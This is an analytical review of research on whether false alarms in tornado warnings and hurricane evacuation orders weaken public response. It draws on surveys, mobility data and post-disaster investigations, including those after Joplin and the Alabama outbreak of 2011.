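Ripberger and colleagues treat beliefs about accuracy as a cause of trust, while Trainor and colleagues treat them as a result of it. In Trainor's survey, each step up a five-point scale of trust in local weather providers was associated with about 25% lower odds of rating false alarms as more frequent. Someone who has watched the same television meteorologist for 20 years may forgive or forget a false alarm. But both teams surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the trust or the beliefs came first. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge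 that the influence probably runs both ways.

Their correlations contain a further puzzle. Trust was lower in counties with a higher actual FAR, and this link (−0.122) was stronger than the one between actual and perceived FAR (0.075). If false alarms reduced trust only by making people think false alarms were common, the correlation between actual FAR and trust should be roughly the product of the two steps:

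Expected correlation = 0.075 × (−0.168) = −0.013

The observed correlation is about nine times as large. Perhaps people lose confidence after each false alarm but do not remember the alarms well enough to report them later. Or the counties may have differed in other ways. The survey covered only 17 storms, so a few popular or unpopular local weather presenters could have produced a correlation of this size.

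### Perceived false alarms and action

If people's beliefs about false alarms affect their response more than the official record does, those who think false alarms are common should do less when a warning comes. The studies that tested this have conflicting results even on whether they do less or more.

Lindell, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptions and expected immediate reactions to tornado warning polygons*, showed 155 people maps of 15 hypothetical warnings. The participants were students at Texas A&M University (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2016, *Individuals' Responses to Tornado Warning Polygons*). They rated how likely a tornado was to strike their location and how likely they would be to take each of nine actions. The more likely they thought a strike was, the more they expected to shelter.

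The table combines this study with the other three. An odds ratio above 1 means that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act. The results for the two student studies are as Lim and colleagues report them.

| Study | People | Response | Result for people who perceived more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | 640 Nebraska students | Seeking shelter | Less likely |
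| Lindell and colleagues | 155 Texas students | Expecting to shelter at once | Very slightly less likely, not significant |
| Trainor and colleagues | Adults after 17 storms | Any action | Odds ratio 1.18 per step on a three-step scale (0.77 to 1.80) |
| Lim and colleagues | Adults in 12 southeastern states | Physical action | Odds ratio 1.17 for 20 points (about 1.09 to 1.27) |

Lindell and colleagues measured past experience of false alarms instead of a perceived FAR. With only 155 participants, a correlation had to reach about 0.16 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Their maps also suggest why personal tallies of false alarms differ from official ones. Participants thought a tornado was most likely at the center of the warning polygon but still possible just outside it. Someone who lives a mile beyond the edge may feel warned, see nothing happen and remember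 a false alarm, even though no warning covered their house.

Trainor and colleagues found no clear link with sheltering either. The odds ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.57 to 2.28, so the effect could be sizable in either direction.

The result from the Southeast is the most precise and the strangest. It suggests that people who perceive more false alarms are slightly more likely to act. Caution could explain this. A woman who takes her children to the hallway for every warning notices each time no tornado comes, while a neighbor who sleeps through the sirens doesn't notice the false alarms. The woman would report a higher perceived FAR and more action than her neighbor, even if the false alarms had not encouraged her to act.

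The way people answer surveys could also explain it. Lim and colleagues asked how accurate tornado alerts were, and people who rated them higher were also more likely to have acted (an odds ratio of about 1.4 per 20 points). These ratings were almost uncorrelated with people's answers about false alarms (0.079 and 0.033). The correlation should be strongly negative, because someone who thinks many warnings are false should think fewer are accurate. The team suggests that people regard false alarms and accuracy as separate topics, and a resident may well call a warning accurate because it correctly described a dangerous storm. But some people choose high numbers on any scale and tend to answer "yes" when asked whether they did something sensible. A modest number of them would be enough to produce an odds ratio of 1.17.

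The Nebraska result has similar weaknesses in the other direction. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found that many students liked to confirm the danger for themselves before sheltering, and some chose never to shelter. Local folklore had also persuaded students that the city was safer than the surrounding countryside. A student who believes this will expect warnings for the city to be false and will not shelter, whatever the record of past warnings. Students who ignored a warning for some other reason might also justify it afterwards by saying that warnings are usually wrong.

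Both results could be correct, because Lim and colleagues counted collecting supplies as action, while Jauernic and Van Den Broeke asked about shelter.

### Relief, and good intentions

False alarms do not seem to make most people angry. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 people on how often they felt each of 17 emotions during a tornado warning and after a false alarm. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.63 points higher after the false alarm than during the warning, gratitude was 1.38 points higher, and fear was 1.18 points lower. Anger, contempt and disgust barely changed.

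The relief is not surprising, since people would also feel it after a real tornado missed them. The lack of extra anger is more informative, because false alarms could erode trust by making people resent forecasters. A minority may still be resentful even if average anger is no higher, and a third of the people in the telephone survey had defined false alarms as warnings without good cause.

Lim and colleagues also asked what people would do after false alarms, with mixed results:

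| After false alarms, I am more likely to... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Listen to future warnings and follow directions | 57.9% |
| Seek additional information before deciding whether to act | 55% |
| Prepare for the next warning | 49.5% |
| Share future warnings | 49.1% |
| Be critical of future warnings | 44.3% |
| Second-guess future warnings | 38.3% |

At least 13% must have agreed with both of the first two statements, saying that they would follow directions and that they would check before deciding. Checking is sensible when there is time, but recent warnings issued before the tornado have given people only about 16 minutes on average. Someone who spends ten minutes looking for a second opinion may not reach a shelter. A cry-wolf effect could therefore be a delay in responding, which a yes-or-no question about action would not detect.

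All six statements began the same way, so people who readily agree with statements would look both more obedient and more skeptical. Promising on a questionnaire to follow directions is also easier than following them, which could mean waking two children at 2 a.m. and carrying them to a neighbor's basement.

The same objection applies to Ripberger and colleagues. A survey can link trust to a hypothetical choice partly because people who have just said they trust the National Weather Service would feel inconsistent saying they would ignore its warning a few questions later. When Trainor and colleagues asked people about a storm they had just been through, the link was weaker. Each step up the trust scale raised the odds of taking any action by about 30%, but the interval for the odds ratio, 0.98 to 1.73, just includes no effect. They found no sign that trust increased sheltering. In the southeastern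 survey, people who considered alerts accurate reported more action, which gives the link some support, but those reports could date from years earlier.

### An effect that nobody perceives

Trainor and colleagues are left with an odd combination. People sheltered less where the actual FAR was high, but what they believed about false alarms was almost unrelated to either the actual FAR or their own behavior. Their correlations give a rough idea of how much of the link with sheltering could have passed through belief or trust:

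Through perceived FAR: 0.075 × (−0.026) = −0.002

Through trust: −0.122 × 0.021 = −0.003

Observed correlation between actual FAR and sheltering: −0.196

Together, the two routes account for about 2% of the link.

A vague survey question would make beliefs look less important than they are, because random errors in the answers weaken both correlations involving perceived FAR. But for perceived FAR to account for the whole effect, about 99% of the variation in people's answers would have to be random error. Even if both correlations were at the favorable ends of their margins of error, more than 90% would have to be. People's definitions of a false alarm vary a lot, but they are unlikely to vary enough to produce that much error.

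People could also learn from false alarms without counting them. A family that has gone down to the basement several times for nothing may stop going, yet still believe that false alarms are rare. A newcomer who sees the neighbors standing on their porches during a warning may copy them. After a long run of false alarms, local television stations might treat warnings less urgently, and their viewers would then shelter less without having formed any opinion about the FAR. In each case the cry-wolf effect would be real, but a survey question about perceived FAR would not detect it. No one has yet tested these explanations in the tornado surveys.

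Confounding is the simpler explanation. Each county's FAR probably included the storm that people were asked about, so a tornado that day would have lowered the FAR and encouraged people to shelter. It would also have made forecasters look competent, which could explain why trust was higher and people thought false alarms were slightly rarer where the FAR was low. This one flaw could therefore produce all three correlations even if nobody remembered an earlier warning.

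Sutter and Simmons's casualty study avoids that flaw, but it contains no information about what anyone believed.

Comparing newcomers with long-time residents would help show whether habit or confounding explains the link between a county's FAR and sheltering. If people had lost the habit of sheltering because of false alarms they had experienced, the link should be weak among newcomers and strong among people who had lived in the county for a decade. If the storm itself produced the link, it should be about equally strong in both groups.

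## Hurricane evacuations after storms that missed

The tornado surveys compared people in different counties, usually after a single event. Hurricane researchers can ask the same person about several storms and check whether someone who left home for a hurricane that missed was less willing to leave for the next one. Most of these studies found little sign of a cry-wolf effect, although differences between the storms could hide one.

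Evacuations are also easier to remember than tornado warnings. Six hurricanes threatened South Carolina between 1996 and 1999, and anyone who drove inland for one of them probably knew afterwards whether it had struck their town. Researchers therefore depend less on an official ratio that residents have never heard of.

Evacuating is expensive and can be dangerous. As Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, drivers ran out of gas, food and water in stalled traffic, and a bus carrying nursing home residents caught fire, killing 24 of them. Public Health Watch (2026) puts the deaths in the evacuation at 107, while the storm itself killed six Texans. Someone who has been through an evacuation like that unnecessarily has a better reason to ignore the next order than someone who spent half an hour in a basement because of a false tornado warning. If false alarms weaken people's response to any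 kind of warning, they should weaken their response to hurricane evacuation orders.

Evacuation orders have no official definition of a false alarm. Researchers usually mean an order for a place that the hurricane then missed. These cases are near misses, because the threat was real. Some people evacuate from areas where an order is unlikely to apply. Cutter, Emrich and colleagues surveyed 3,272 coastal residents for the *2011 South Carolina Hurricane Evacuation Behavioral Study* (2011), and 41% of those living just outside the storm-surge zones said they had evacuated at some time.

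### Bertha and Fran

In the summer of 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, eight weeks apart. Both storms struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, used the two storms to test whether the first miss had made people ignore the second order. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) presented their results to emergency managers.

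Less than two weeks after Fran, interviewers questioned residents for five to ten minutes each at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores. They interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head, in the south of the state, and 143 in Myrtle Beach, in the north. About three-quarters of the people they approached agreed to take part.

For Bertha, 42% had evacuated, and for Fran, 60%. Most people (76%) had made the same choice both times. These three figures are enough to estimate how many people left for Bertha and then stayed for Fran, which is what a cry-wolf effect would look like:

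Changed their choice = 100% − 76% = 24%

Net rise in evacuation = 60% − 42% = 18%

Left for Bertha only = (24% − 18%) ÷ 2 = 3%

Left for Fran only = 24% − 3% = 21%

Only about 3% of the sample left for Hurricane Bertha but stayed home for Hurricane Fran, or one in 14 of those who had left for Bertha. This estimate assumes that everyone was in the area for both storms, but the interviewers required people to have been there for only one.

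Few people cited false alarms as a reason for their decisions. Those who stayed mostly said that a serious hit was unlikely or that their home was safe. When asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, 48% said it would depend, about a third said yes and 21% said no. A few of those who said no complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often" or that the last few storms hadn't hit. But 81% of the people who said no had stayed home for both Bertha and Fran, so they could not have been reacting to a wasted trip in 1996.

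Dow and Cutter concluded that crying wolf played only a minor role. Dow was more concerned about people who seemed unwilling to leave under any circumstances. She estimated that they made up about 30% of residents, although only 21% had answered no.

Fran is an awkward test of this conclusion because it was stronger and larger than Bertha throughout its approach, so more people would probably have evacuated for it anyway. Fran's strength could have more than offset any reluctance caused by Bertha's miss. Two storms are also a short series, and people might tolerate one or two unnecessary evacuations but refuse to leave again after three.

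### The state that Bertha hit

A separate survey avoids the problem of the difference in strength. Earl Baker, a consultant on hurricane evacuations, interviewed 815 people by telephone in January 1997 for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Half lived around Myrtle Beach, which Bertha had missed, and half in southeastern North Carolina, where it had come ashore. Baker did not set out to test the cry-wolf effect, but the results in *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (1997) can be used to compare evacuees whose coast Bertha missed with those whose coast it hit.

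| | South Carolina | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Evacuated for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Bertha, then left again for Fran | 89% | 91% |
| Stayed for Bertha, then left for Fran | 29% | 28% |
| Heard a mandatory order for Bertha | 29% | 28% |
| Heard a mandatory order for Fran | 44% | 37% |

Fran was the stronger storm for both states, but only South Carolinians had evacuated for a hurricane, Bertha, that went elsewhere. If that had discouraged them, a smaller share of Bertha evacuees should have left again for Fran in South Carolina than in North Carolina. The shares differed by two percentage points. With 126 Bertha evacuees in the South Carolina sample and 162 in the North Carolina one, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The results are therefore consistent with Bertha's miss having reduced repeat evacuation by up to about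 nine points, but not by much more.

The two states differed in ways that complicate the comparison. Early forecasts showed Fran heading toward Georgia and later ones moved its landfall north, so North Carolinians eventually had more reason to leave. That would make a cry-wolf effect in South Carolina look larger than it was. But the share of people who heard a mandatory order rose more in South Carolina, which would make the effect look smaller. Some North Carolinians may also have returned to undamaged homes after Bertha and decided that they hadn't needed to leave.

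The orders explain only part of the rise in South Carolina. For Bertha, 18% of people there who heard no official notice left, along with 38% of those who heard a recommendation and 56% of those who heard a mandatory order. If people had responded to each message in the same way for Fran:

Expected evacuation for Fran = 0.38 × 18% + 0.18 × 38% + 0.44 × 56% = 38%

The other 11 points of the rise to 49% came from people responding more strongly to the same kind of message, despite one earlier miss. They most likely did so because Fran was more dangerous.

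Like Dow and Cutter, Baker found that few people blamed earlier false alarms for their decision to stay. Fewer than 10% of those who stayed for Fran mentioned having left unnecessarily for a past storm.

### The same people through six storms

Dow and Cutter later followed some residents through a longer series of storms that missed. In September 1998, after Hurricane Bonnie, they interviewed people in Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, and 223 agreed to further surveys. A year later, after Hurricane Floyd, they mailed questionnaires and received 123 back. *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter 2000) gives this group's evacuation rates for six storms, all of which came ashore elsewhere.

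| Storm | Date | Maximum wind (mph) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

More people evacuated for stronger storms. Bertha and Bonnie are the fairest comparison, because their winds peaked at the same speed and Bonnie came after two misses. Slightly more people left for Bonnie. If about a quarter of the group changed their choice between the two storms, as in 1996, the 95% interval for the change in evacuation runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 15. A large cry-wolf effect would be hard to reconcile with that range, although Bonnie may have been a little stronger at landfall.

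The last two rows fit the cry-wolf effect better. Irene's winds were slightly stronger than Dennis's, yet only 7% evacuated for Irene, which came a month after the Floyd evacuation. But the drop amounts to about a dozen people, and wind speed doesn't show how close forecasters expected each storm to come. Floyd's traffic could also have kept people at home. About half a million South Carolinians had evacuated by road, and a 100-mile drive sometimes took more than 15 hours.

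Dow (2000), in *Learning from the Hurricane Floyd Evacuation in South Carolina*, reported that 11% of coastal residents who stayed for Floyd gave traffic as a reason, and that it had not been among the top three reasons in the team's earlier surveys. A bad journey could deter someone from evacuating again even if the hurricane had destroyed their street while they were away. Counting every later refusal to evacuate as a cry-wolf effect would confuse the burden of evacuating with doubts about the warning.

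People's stated plans were a poor guide to what the most reluctant would do. Of those who said in 1998 that they would not evacuate again, 70% left for Floyd, compared with 97% of those who had said they would. The group who would never leave, which had worried Dow two years earlier, was evidently smaller than it had seemed. This result is also a reason to be careful with the tornado surveys that asked people to predict how false alarms would affect them.

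However, Dow and Cutter recruited this group because its members were convenient to interview, and 89% of them had evacuated before Floyd, compared with 44% of people in a random telephone survey of 536 households on the South Carolina coast. People who had lost patience with hurricane warnings might well have ignored the questionnaire. In the telephone survey, 62% of Horry County residents had left for Floyd, not 84%.

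Even that lower figure is close to the 64% for the whole coast, although Horry County had seen four near misses in three years. Its residents may have needed extra encouragement to evacuate at a similar rate, since Floyd was heading for the North Carolina coast just beyond them. In both surveys, more than 80% of respondents said evacuation had been the right response, given the uncertainty about the storm's path.

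Dow also described a study by Whitehead and colleagues that followed North Carolina residents through Bonnie, Dennis and Floyd. These residents, too, were less likely to evacuate for Dennis than for Bonnie, and more likely to evacuate for Floyd.

None of these studies covers more than about three years, and a slower effect could take decades to appear. Baker found that longer-term residents of the Carolina coast were less likely to leave for Fran. In North Carolina, newcomers tended to live nearer the beach, which could explain the difference, but in South Carolina they did not. *Factors Associated With Evacuation From Hurricane Isabel in North Carolina, 2003* (Horney, MacDonald and colleagues, 2010) also found that long-time residents evacuated less. Long-time residents have lived through more misses, so a slow cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern. But they have also had more chances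 to ride out a storm safely at home, and they may have closer ties to neighbors who stay. Horney and colleagues found that people in close-knit neighborhoods left less often.

### Obeying officials without relying on them

Dow and Cutter expected that if crying wolf were a serious problem, people would stop seeing official information as reliable. When they asked people to name the most reliable source, 15 to 18% chose the Weather Channel and about 6 to 8% chose the governor's office. In a note published with her talk, Dow described a "significant reduction in the credibility of governmental officials", though the false alarms had not changed people's decisions to leave.

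If so, false alarms would damage trust without weakening the response, at least for a while. But Dow and Cutter had not surveyed the same people before the two misses, so they could not show that the misses had damaged the governor's credibility. The wording of the question also makes the difference between sources look larger than it is. Someone who trusts both the governor and the Weather Channel can name only one as the most reliable, and would naturally choose the Weather Channel because it has satellite pictures.

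In the later Horry County survey, people rated each source separately. Twenty-seven percent said the Weather Channel overestimated the risk, and the same share said so of the governor. More people thought the Weather Channel got it "just right" (57%, against 39% for the governor), partly because many gave no opinion of the governor.

Orders also seem to have influenced many people who would not have named the governor as their best source. In Baker's survey, 48% of South Carolinians who left for Fran cited advice or orders from elected officials as a reason. Among respondents who heard a mandatory order, 70% left, compared with 31% of those who heard no official notice. Memory may explain some of that gap, because people who evacuated have more reason to remember being told to leave.

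Phone-location data avoid that problem. Anand (2024), in *Examination of Community Responses to Hurricane Evacuation Orders Using High-Fidelity Mobility Data*, used them to study Hurricane Dorian, for which 12 Florida counties ordered about 600,000 people to leave in 2019. Anand compared small neighborhoods mostly inside the mandatory zones with others outside them, before and after each order:

Effect of the order = change in evacuation inside the zone − change outside it

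The orders raised evacuation by about eight percentage points. This is far less than the 39-point gap in Baker's survey, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the phone data include people who never heard the order and Dorian stayed offshore as it passed Florida. The result shows that an order can lead people to evacuate even when they can see the same forecasts as everyone else. In the tornado surveys, people who trusted forecasters more were also more likely to say they intended to shelter, but people apparently don't need to regard an official as the best source of information to follow the official's order.

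### Pooling the studies

Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricanes with 11 studies of responses to hypothetical ones. The most consistent predictors of evacuation were official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risk area, seeing the weather worsen or other people leave, and expecting severe personal harm; past unnecessary evacuations were not among them.

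In the doctoral dissertation *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, Shih-Kai Huang (2014) found five studies of real storms that measured experience of "unnecessary" evacuation, meaning evacuation from an area that the hurricane then missed. Four reported that this experience was negatively correlated with evacuating again. The average correlation was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.04, so it was not distinguishable from zero.

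If half of all residents had evacuated unnecessarily in the past and half of all residents left for the next storm, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that 47% of those who had evacuated unnecessarily left, compared with 53% of the others. The interval runs from 15 points lower to 4 points higher for those who had evacuated unnecessarily. By the same conversion, the average correlation for an official warning, 0.36, corresponds to an evacuation rate 36 points higher.

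The pooled result is therefore compatible with no effect or with a modest cry-wolf effect. Huang considered an average meaningful only if it included at least six studies, and this one includes five. The results of those five ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so the studies may not have been measuring the same thing.

Comparing people who have evacuated unnecessarily with everyone else is also misleading, because the first group consists entirely of people who are willing to evacuate. Baker's survey shows how much this matters. Every South Carolinian who left for Bertha had made an unnecessary trip, and 89% of them left for Fran, compared with 29% of those who had stayed:

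Correlation = (0.89 − 0.29) × √(0.34 × 0.66) ÷ √(0.49 × 0.51) = 0.57

This correlation arises because cautious people left both times and stubborn people stayed both times, not because false alarms strongly encourage evacuation. None of the five studies found a correlation nearly as high, so they presumably asked about unnecessary evacuations in some other way. Any remaining bias of this kind would hide a cry-wolf effect, which makes the slightly negative average harder to dismiss. It is better to compare evacuees whose area the storm missed with evacuees whose area it hit, as in the two Carolinas.

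Huang excluded studies in which people only rated their own reasons for leaving or staying, partly because people have poor insight into the causes of their behavior. The same objection applies to Dow and Cutter's finding that few residents blamed false alarms. Their finding that few residents left once and then stayed is stronger evidence.

In *Factors Affecting Households' Evacuation Departure Timing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data on 1,036 households from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita to study when people left. They included unnecessary evacuations in their diagram of possible influences but not among the predictors in the models they reported, so the paper adds little on this question.

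### Two ways to describe a miss

A hurricane that misses can make people less cautious even if they do not blame the forecasters. Someone may believe that the warning was justified and still conclude that their town or house can withstand a hurricane. Better forecasts would do little to change that belief, but they should reduce a cry-wolf effect.

Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested this idea with written scenarios in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). They defined a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. People who had near misses in mind took fewer precautions against the next threat. Professional risk experts made the same mistake as the general public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*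 (2011).

The effect depends on how people interpret the miss. In an article on PreventionWeb, the researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, which make people feel protected, from "vulnerable" ones, which make them feel exposed. The same storm can be either. After a hurricane weakens just before landfall, a mayor could truthfully say that the sea wall held and the town came through, or that the water stopped a foot below the top of the wall and would have flooded 400 homes if the storm had kept its strength. The team's work suggests that people who hear the second description will be more careful next time.

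The same three researchers explain the harm in a later paper, whose abstract the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later situations and make riskier choices. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this.

These experiments seem to conflict with what happened in South Carolina, where near misses did not make people stay home. The findings are compatible if South Carolinians saw Bertha and Fran as disasters that almost happened. Nearly everyone in the Horry County group had the Weather Channel, and Fran caused $1.275 billion in insured losses in neighboring North Carolina. Watching the coverage would have made it hard to conclude that hurricanes were harmless. Nobody asked residents how they interpreted the misses, so this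 explanation is a guess.

The experiments also measured choices about imaginary storms, which had no real consequences for participants. This may matter less than it seems, since Huang, Lindell and Prater found similar results in real and hypothetical studies for 10 of the 17 variables they compared. But the results for near-miss experience may not match as well, because reading a paragraph about a past storm is a weak substitute for living through one.

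Officials can influence how people interpret a false alarm by explaining what happened. In a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) writes that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. Repeated false alarms are more likely to weaken the response, according to Mackie, though information after the event can make people more willing to accept those too. The note summarizes earlier research and does not report a new test.

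### Following phones from storm to storm

Phone and traffic records now cover enough hurricanes for a much larger version of Dow and Cutter's study. Anand has studied how evacuation differed by income and race in seven hurricanes from 2018 to 2022. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) tries to predict congestion, using estimates of how many people were under evacuation orders and hourly traffic counts from major Florida highways in the ten days before Irma, Ian, Helene and Milton made landfall. Neither study tests whether people responded less where an earlier storm had missed.

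A researcher could use the data to answer the question by taking neighborhoods that were ordered to evacuate for one storm, separating those it damaged from those it spared, and comparing how many phones left each group at the next order. This would repeat the comparison between the Carolinas across thousands of neighborhoods. The result might still depend on how the researcher defined the areas and groups. When Anand redrew the study areas or redefined the income and racial groups, some differences between groups gained statistical significance and others lost it.

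Two storms close together do not by themselves test the cry-wolf effect. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health describes a study that used phone data to compare travel around Helene and Milton, which struck 13 days apart in 2024. Travel out of the region rose sharply before Milton but changed less around Helene. However, Milton mostly threatened coasts that hurricanes often hit, while Helene mostly affected inland areas. Helene was also a disaster, so people could hardly have learned from it that hurricane warnings were false.

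The phone study closest to the cry-wolf effect examines an accusation of crying wolf rather than a false alarm. On September 5, 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, the radio host Rush Limbaugh cast doubt on the forecasts during his broadcast. In the two days before, likely Trump and Clinton supporters had evacuated at about the same rates, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Their rates differed only after the broadcast, and the difference was largest when Google searches for Limbaugh and the hurricane peaked. In earlier major hurricanes, evacuation rates had not differed by political leaning.

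The timing suggests that the broadcasts caused the gap, although other commentators may have contributed. Neighbors with different politics had lived through the same storms and misses, so differences in local false alarms cannot easily explain why some of them stopped evacuating.

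## Investigations and interviews after tornadoes

Surveys and phone records can show whether people acted on a warning, but they reveal little about the minutes between hearing it and taking shelter. After deadly tornadoes, investigators ask survivors about those minutes. Survivors often mention false alarms as a reason they waited, but showing that false alarms caused deaths is much harder.

### Two warnings and two sirens in Joplin

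On May 22, 2011, a tornado up to a mile wide crossed Joplin, Missouri, a city of about 50,000. It killed 161 people, more than any other American tornado since official records began in 1950, even though forecasters had warned the city 17 minutes before it touched down. Two federal teams investigated why so many people died. One spoke to nearly 100 people for the National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011). The other, mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which investigates building failures, drew on interviews with 168 survivors for *Technical Investigation of the May 22, 2011, Tornado in Joplin, Missouri* (Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues, 2014).

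| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | Forecasters issue a tornado watch |
| 5:09 p.m. | They issue a tornado warning for a storm to the north; the warned area includes northeast Joplin |
| 5:11 p.m. | The city sounds its sirens for three minutes |
| 5:17 p.m. | Forecasters warn all of Joplin about a different storm |
| 5:34 p.m. | A tornado touches down southwest of the city |
| 5:38 p.m. | The tornado enters Joplin, and the city sounds its sirens again |
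| 5:50 p.m. | The tornado leaves Joplin |

The northern storm never produced a tornado. When the warning for the whole city came out at 5:17, officials hesitated to sound the sirens again so soon, and waited until someone had seen a tornado on the ground. People who heard the 5:11 siren and turned on the television learned that the danger was to the north.

One man heard that the tornado was seven miles away and went out to the porch with his family to smoke a cigar. When the sirens sounded again, he went back to the television, found regular programming, and still thought the threat was to the north. The tornado destroyed the house as the family reached the top of the basement stairs.

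### How often the sirens had really sounded

The National Weather Service team analyzed interviews with 54 residents. Most had not taken shelter at the first sign of danger, which was usually the siren. Most also said they heard sirens so often that they had stopped taking them seriously. One resident said a siren meant only "a little more water in the gutter." The team concluded that the sirens had lost credibility.

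Kuligowski and colleagues found that, apart from tests, the city had sounded its sirens three times between the start of 2007 and the day of the tornado: for high winds in January 2007, for a weak tornado just outside the city in May 2008, and for winds above 85 mph in May 2009. Dangerous weather had occurred each time.

Official tornado warnings had a much worse record. Forecasters had issued 12 for some part of Joplin in the previous five years, and 11 were false. But the city did not sound its sirens on the days of those 11 warnings, so they cannot explain why residents thought they heard sirens all the time.

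A false-alarm ratio (FAR) of 92% also sounds more unusual than it was. If each warning had a 75% chance of being false, close to the national figure for those years, a city with 12 warnings would quite often do this badly by luck:

Chance of 11 or 12 false alarms = 12 × 0.75^11 × 0.25 + 0.75^12 = 0.16

Siren tests may explain some of the complaints. The city sounded the same continuous tone for one minute every Monday at 10 a.m., weather permitting, although federal guidance suggested monthly tests. It ran more than 200 tests over the period with three real soundings. Some residents may also have heard sirens from the eleven other communities in the county that had them, and others may have been remembering the years before 2007. The investigators did not test any of these explanations.

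The meaning of a siren was also ambiguous in Joplin, because the city sounded the same tone for tornadoes and for winds of 75 mph or more. A siren for an 85-mph wind was correct under that policy, but it would seem like a false alarm to someone who had sheltered in a hallway expecting a tornado. After the disaster, the weather service's regional director pointed out that his agency does not run the sirens, according to Claims Journal's *Many in Joplin, Missouri Ignored Initial Tornado Warnings* (2011).

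There is no national standard for when cities should sound sirens. Kuligowski and colleagues compared more than 75 communities and found that they differed in which hazards set off the sirens, who made the decision and what the tones meant. The official FAR and how often a town hears sirens can therefore change independently. Surveys that compared counties by their official FAR did not measure this difference, so if people mostly learn to ignore sirens rather than official warnings, those surveys used the wrong measure of false alarms.

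### Whether the delay cost lives

In the headline of its summary of the weather service's assessment, the University of Colorado's Natural Hazards Center blamed warning fatigue for part of the death toll. The assessment team had not reached that conclusion. Its leader, Richard Wagenmaker, said it was unclear whether people had died because of the slow response, according to the Southeast Missourian.

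Kuligowski and colleagues later tried to find out what the victims had been doing. Of the 74 people who suffered fatal injuries in houses and apartments, 22 had taken shelter inside, 10 had not, and the actions of the other 42 are unknown. So most of those whose actions are known had roughly followed the warning's instructions. But 82% of Joplin's homes had no basement, and an interior room often gave too little protection against winds that tore houses off their foundations. The investigators found no evidence that anyone underground had died.

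Some people died because they were seconds too late in reaching shelter. At the Elks Lodge, someone came in shouting about the tornado, and all five people in the building ran for the walk-in cooler. None reached it in time, and four died. Another 20 people died outdoors or in vehicles. Faster action would probably have saved some of these people, but that does not mean false alarms had slowed them down. At least two of the people who died at home without taking shelter had been asleep.

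The investigators attributed the delays to two broad causes. Some people did not know a tornado was coming. Others did not believe it would hit them, because they had received conflicting information, distrusted or misunderstood the city's alerts, or thought that tornadoes never struck Joplin. Only one tornado rated EF2 or higher had hit the city since 1950, although 182 had struck within 80 miles. Residents spoke of a "protective bubble," and those who believed in it might have ignored a warning even if forecasters had never issued a false one.

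Paul, Stimers and Caldas (2015), in *Predictors of compliance with tornado warnings issued in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011*, surveyed survivors and judged that the warnings had been adequate and timely. In their regression, four things predicted whether people complied: the number of sources that gave them the warning, whether they were at home, their past experience of tornadoes, and their gender. False alarms were not among these predictors, but the actual FAR was the same for everyone in Joplin, so a survey of that city alone could not have detected its effect.

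Neither federal investigation can show that the city's history of warnings and sirens caused people to delay taking shelter, because people who went straight to the basement had the same history as people who stayed on the porch. Investigators would need to compare the city with a similar one that had fewer false alarms and was hit by a similar tornado.

They also went to Joplin because so many people had died there, and they interviewed only survivors, who knew how the day had ended. Survivors who waited too long may have looked for an explanation afterwards, and frequent sirens are an easy one to accept. There had been only three real soundings in more than four years, so these memories are probably a poor guide to how often the sirens sounded. The interviews are better evidence of what people did between 5:11 and 5:38, especially where many accounts agree with each other and with the recorded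 times.

### The claim that false alarms killed people in Alabama

Soon after Alabama's tornadoes of April 27, 2011, the television meteorologist James Spann wrote in AlabamaWX's *The Warning Process Must Get Better* that false alarms had led to inaction that "could have cost lives." By 2017 he was certain that false alarms had caused deaths in the outbreak.

His evidence was that people had told him "over and over" that the sirens always sounded and nothing ever happened. In a follow-up post, AlabamaWX's *Improving The Warning Process… Part II*, he quoted a Tuscaloosa resident and a University of Alabama gymnast who both compared the warnings to crying wolf. These accounts make it plausible that some people ignored the warnings. But the people he quoted had survived, and neither post identifies anyone who died after ignoring a warning because of earlier false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's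 casualty study supports his claim more strongly, although its data end in 2004.

The deaths in Alabama have other explanations. Spann wrote that many southerners expect to hear a siren before any tornado, and that this "siren mentality" had also killed people. Those people would have relied on sirens too much rather than ignored them. Storms that morning had also cut off power to thousands of people, which would have made the later warnings harder to receive. According to Floyd, in *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)*, Kim Klockow-McClain and her colleagues studied the same outbreak, which also struck other states, and found that people struggled to believe a tornado could hit them personally, even when they accepted that there was one.

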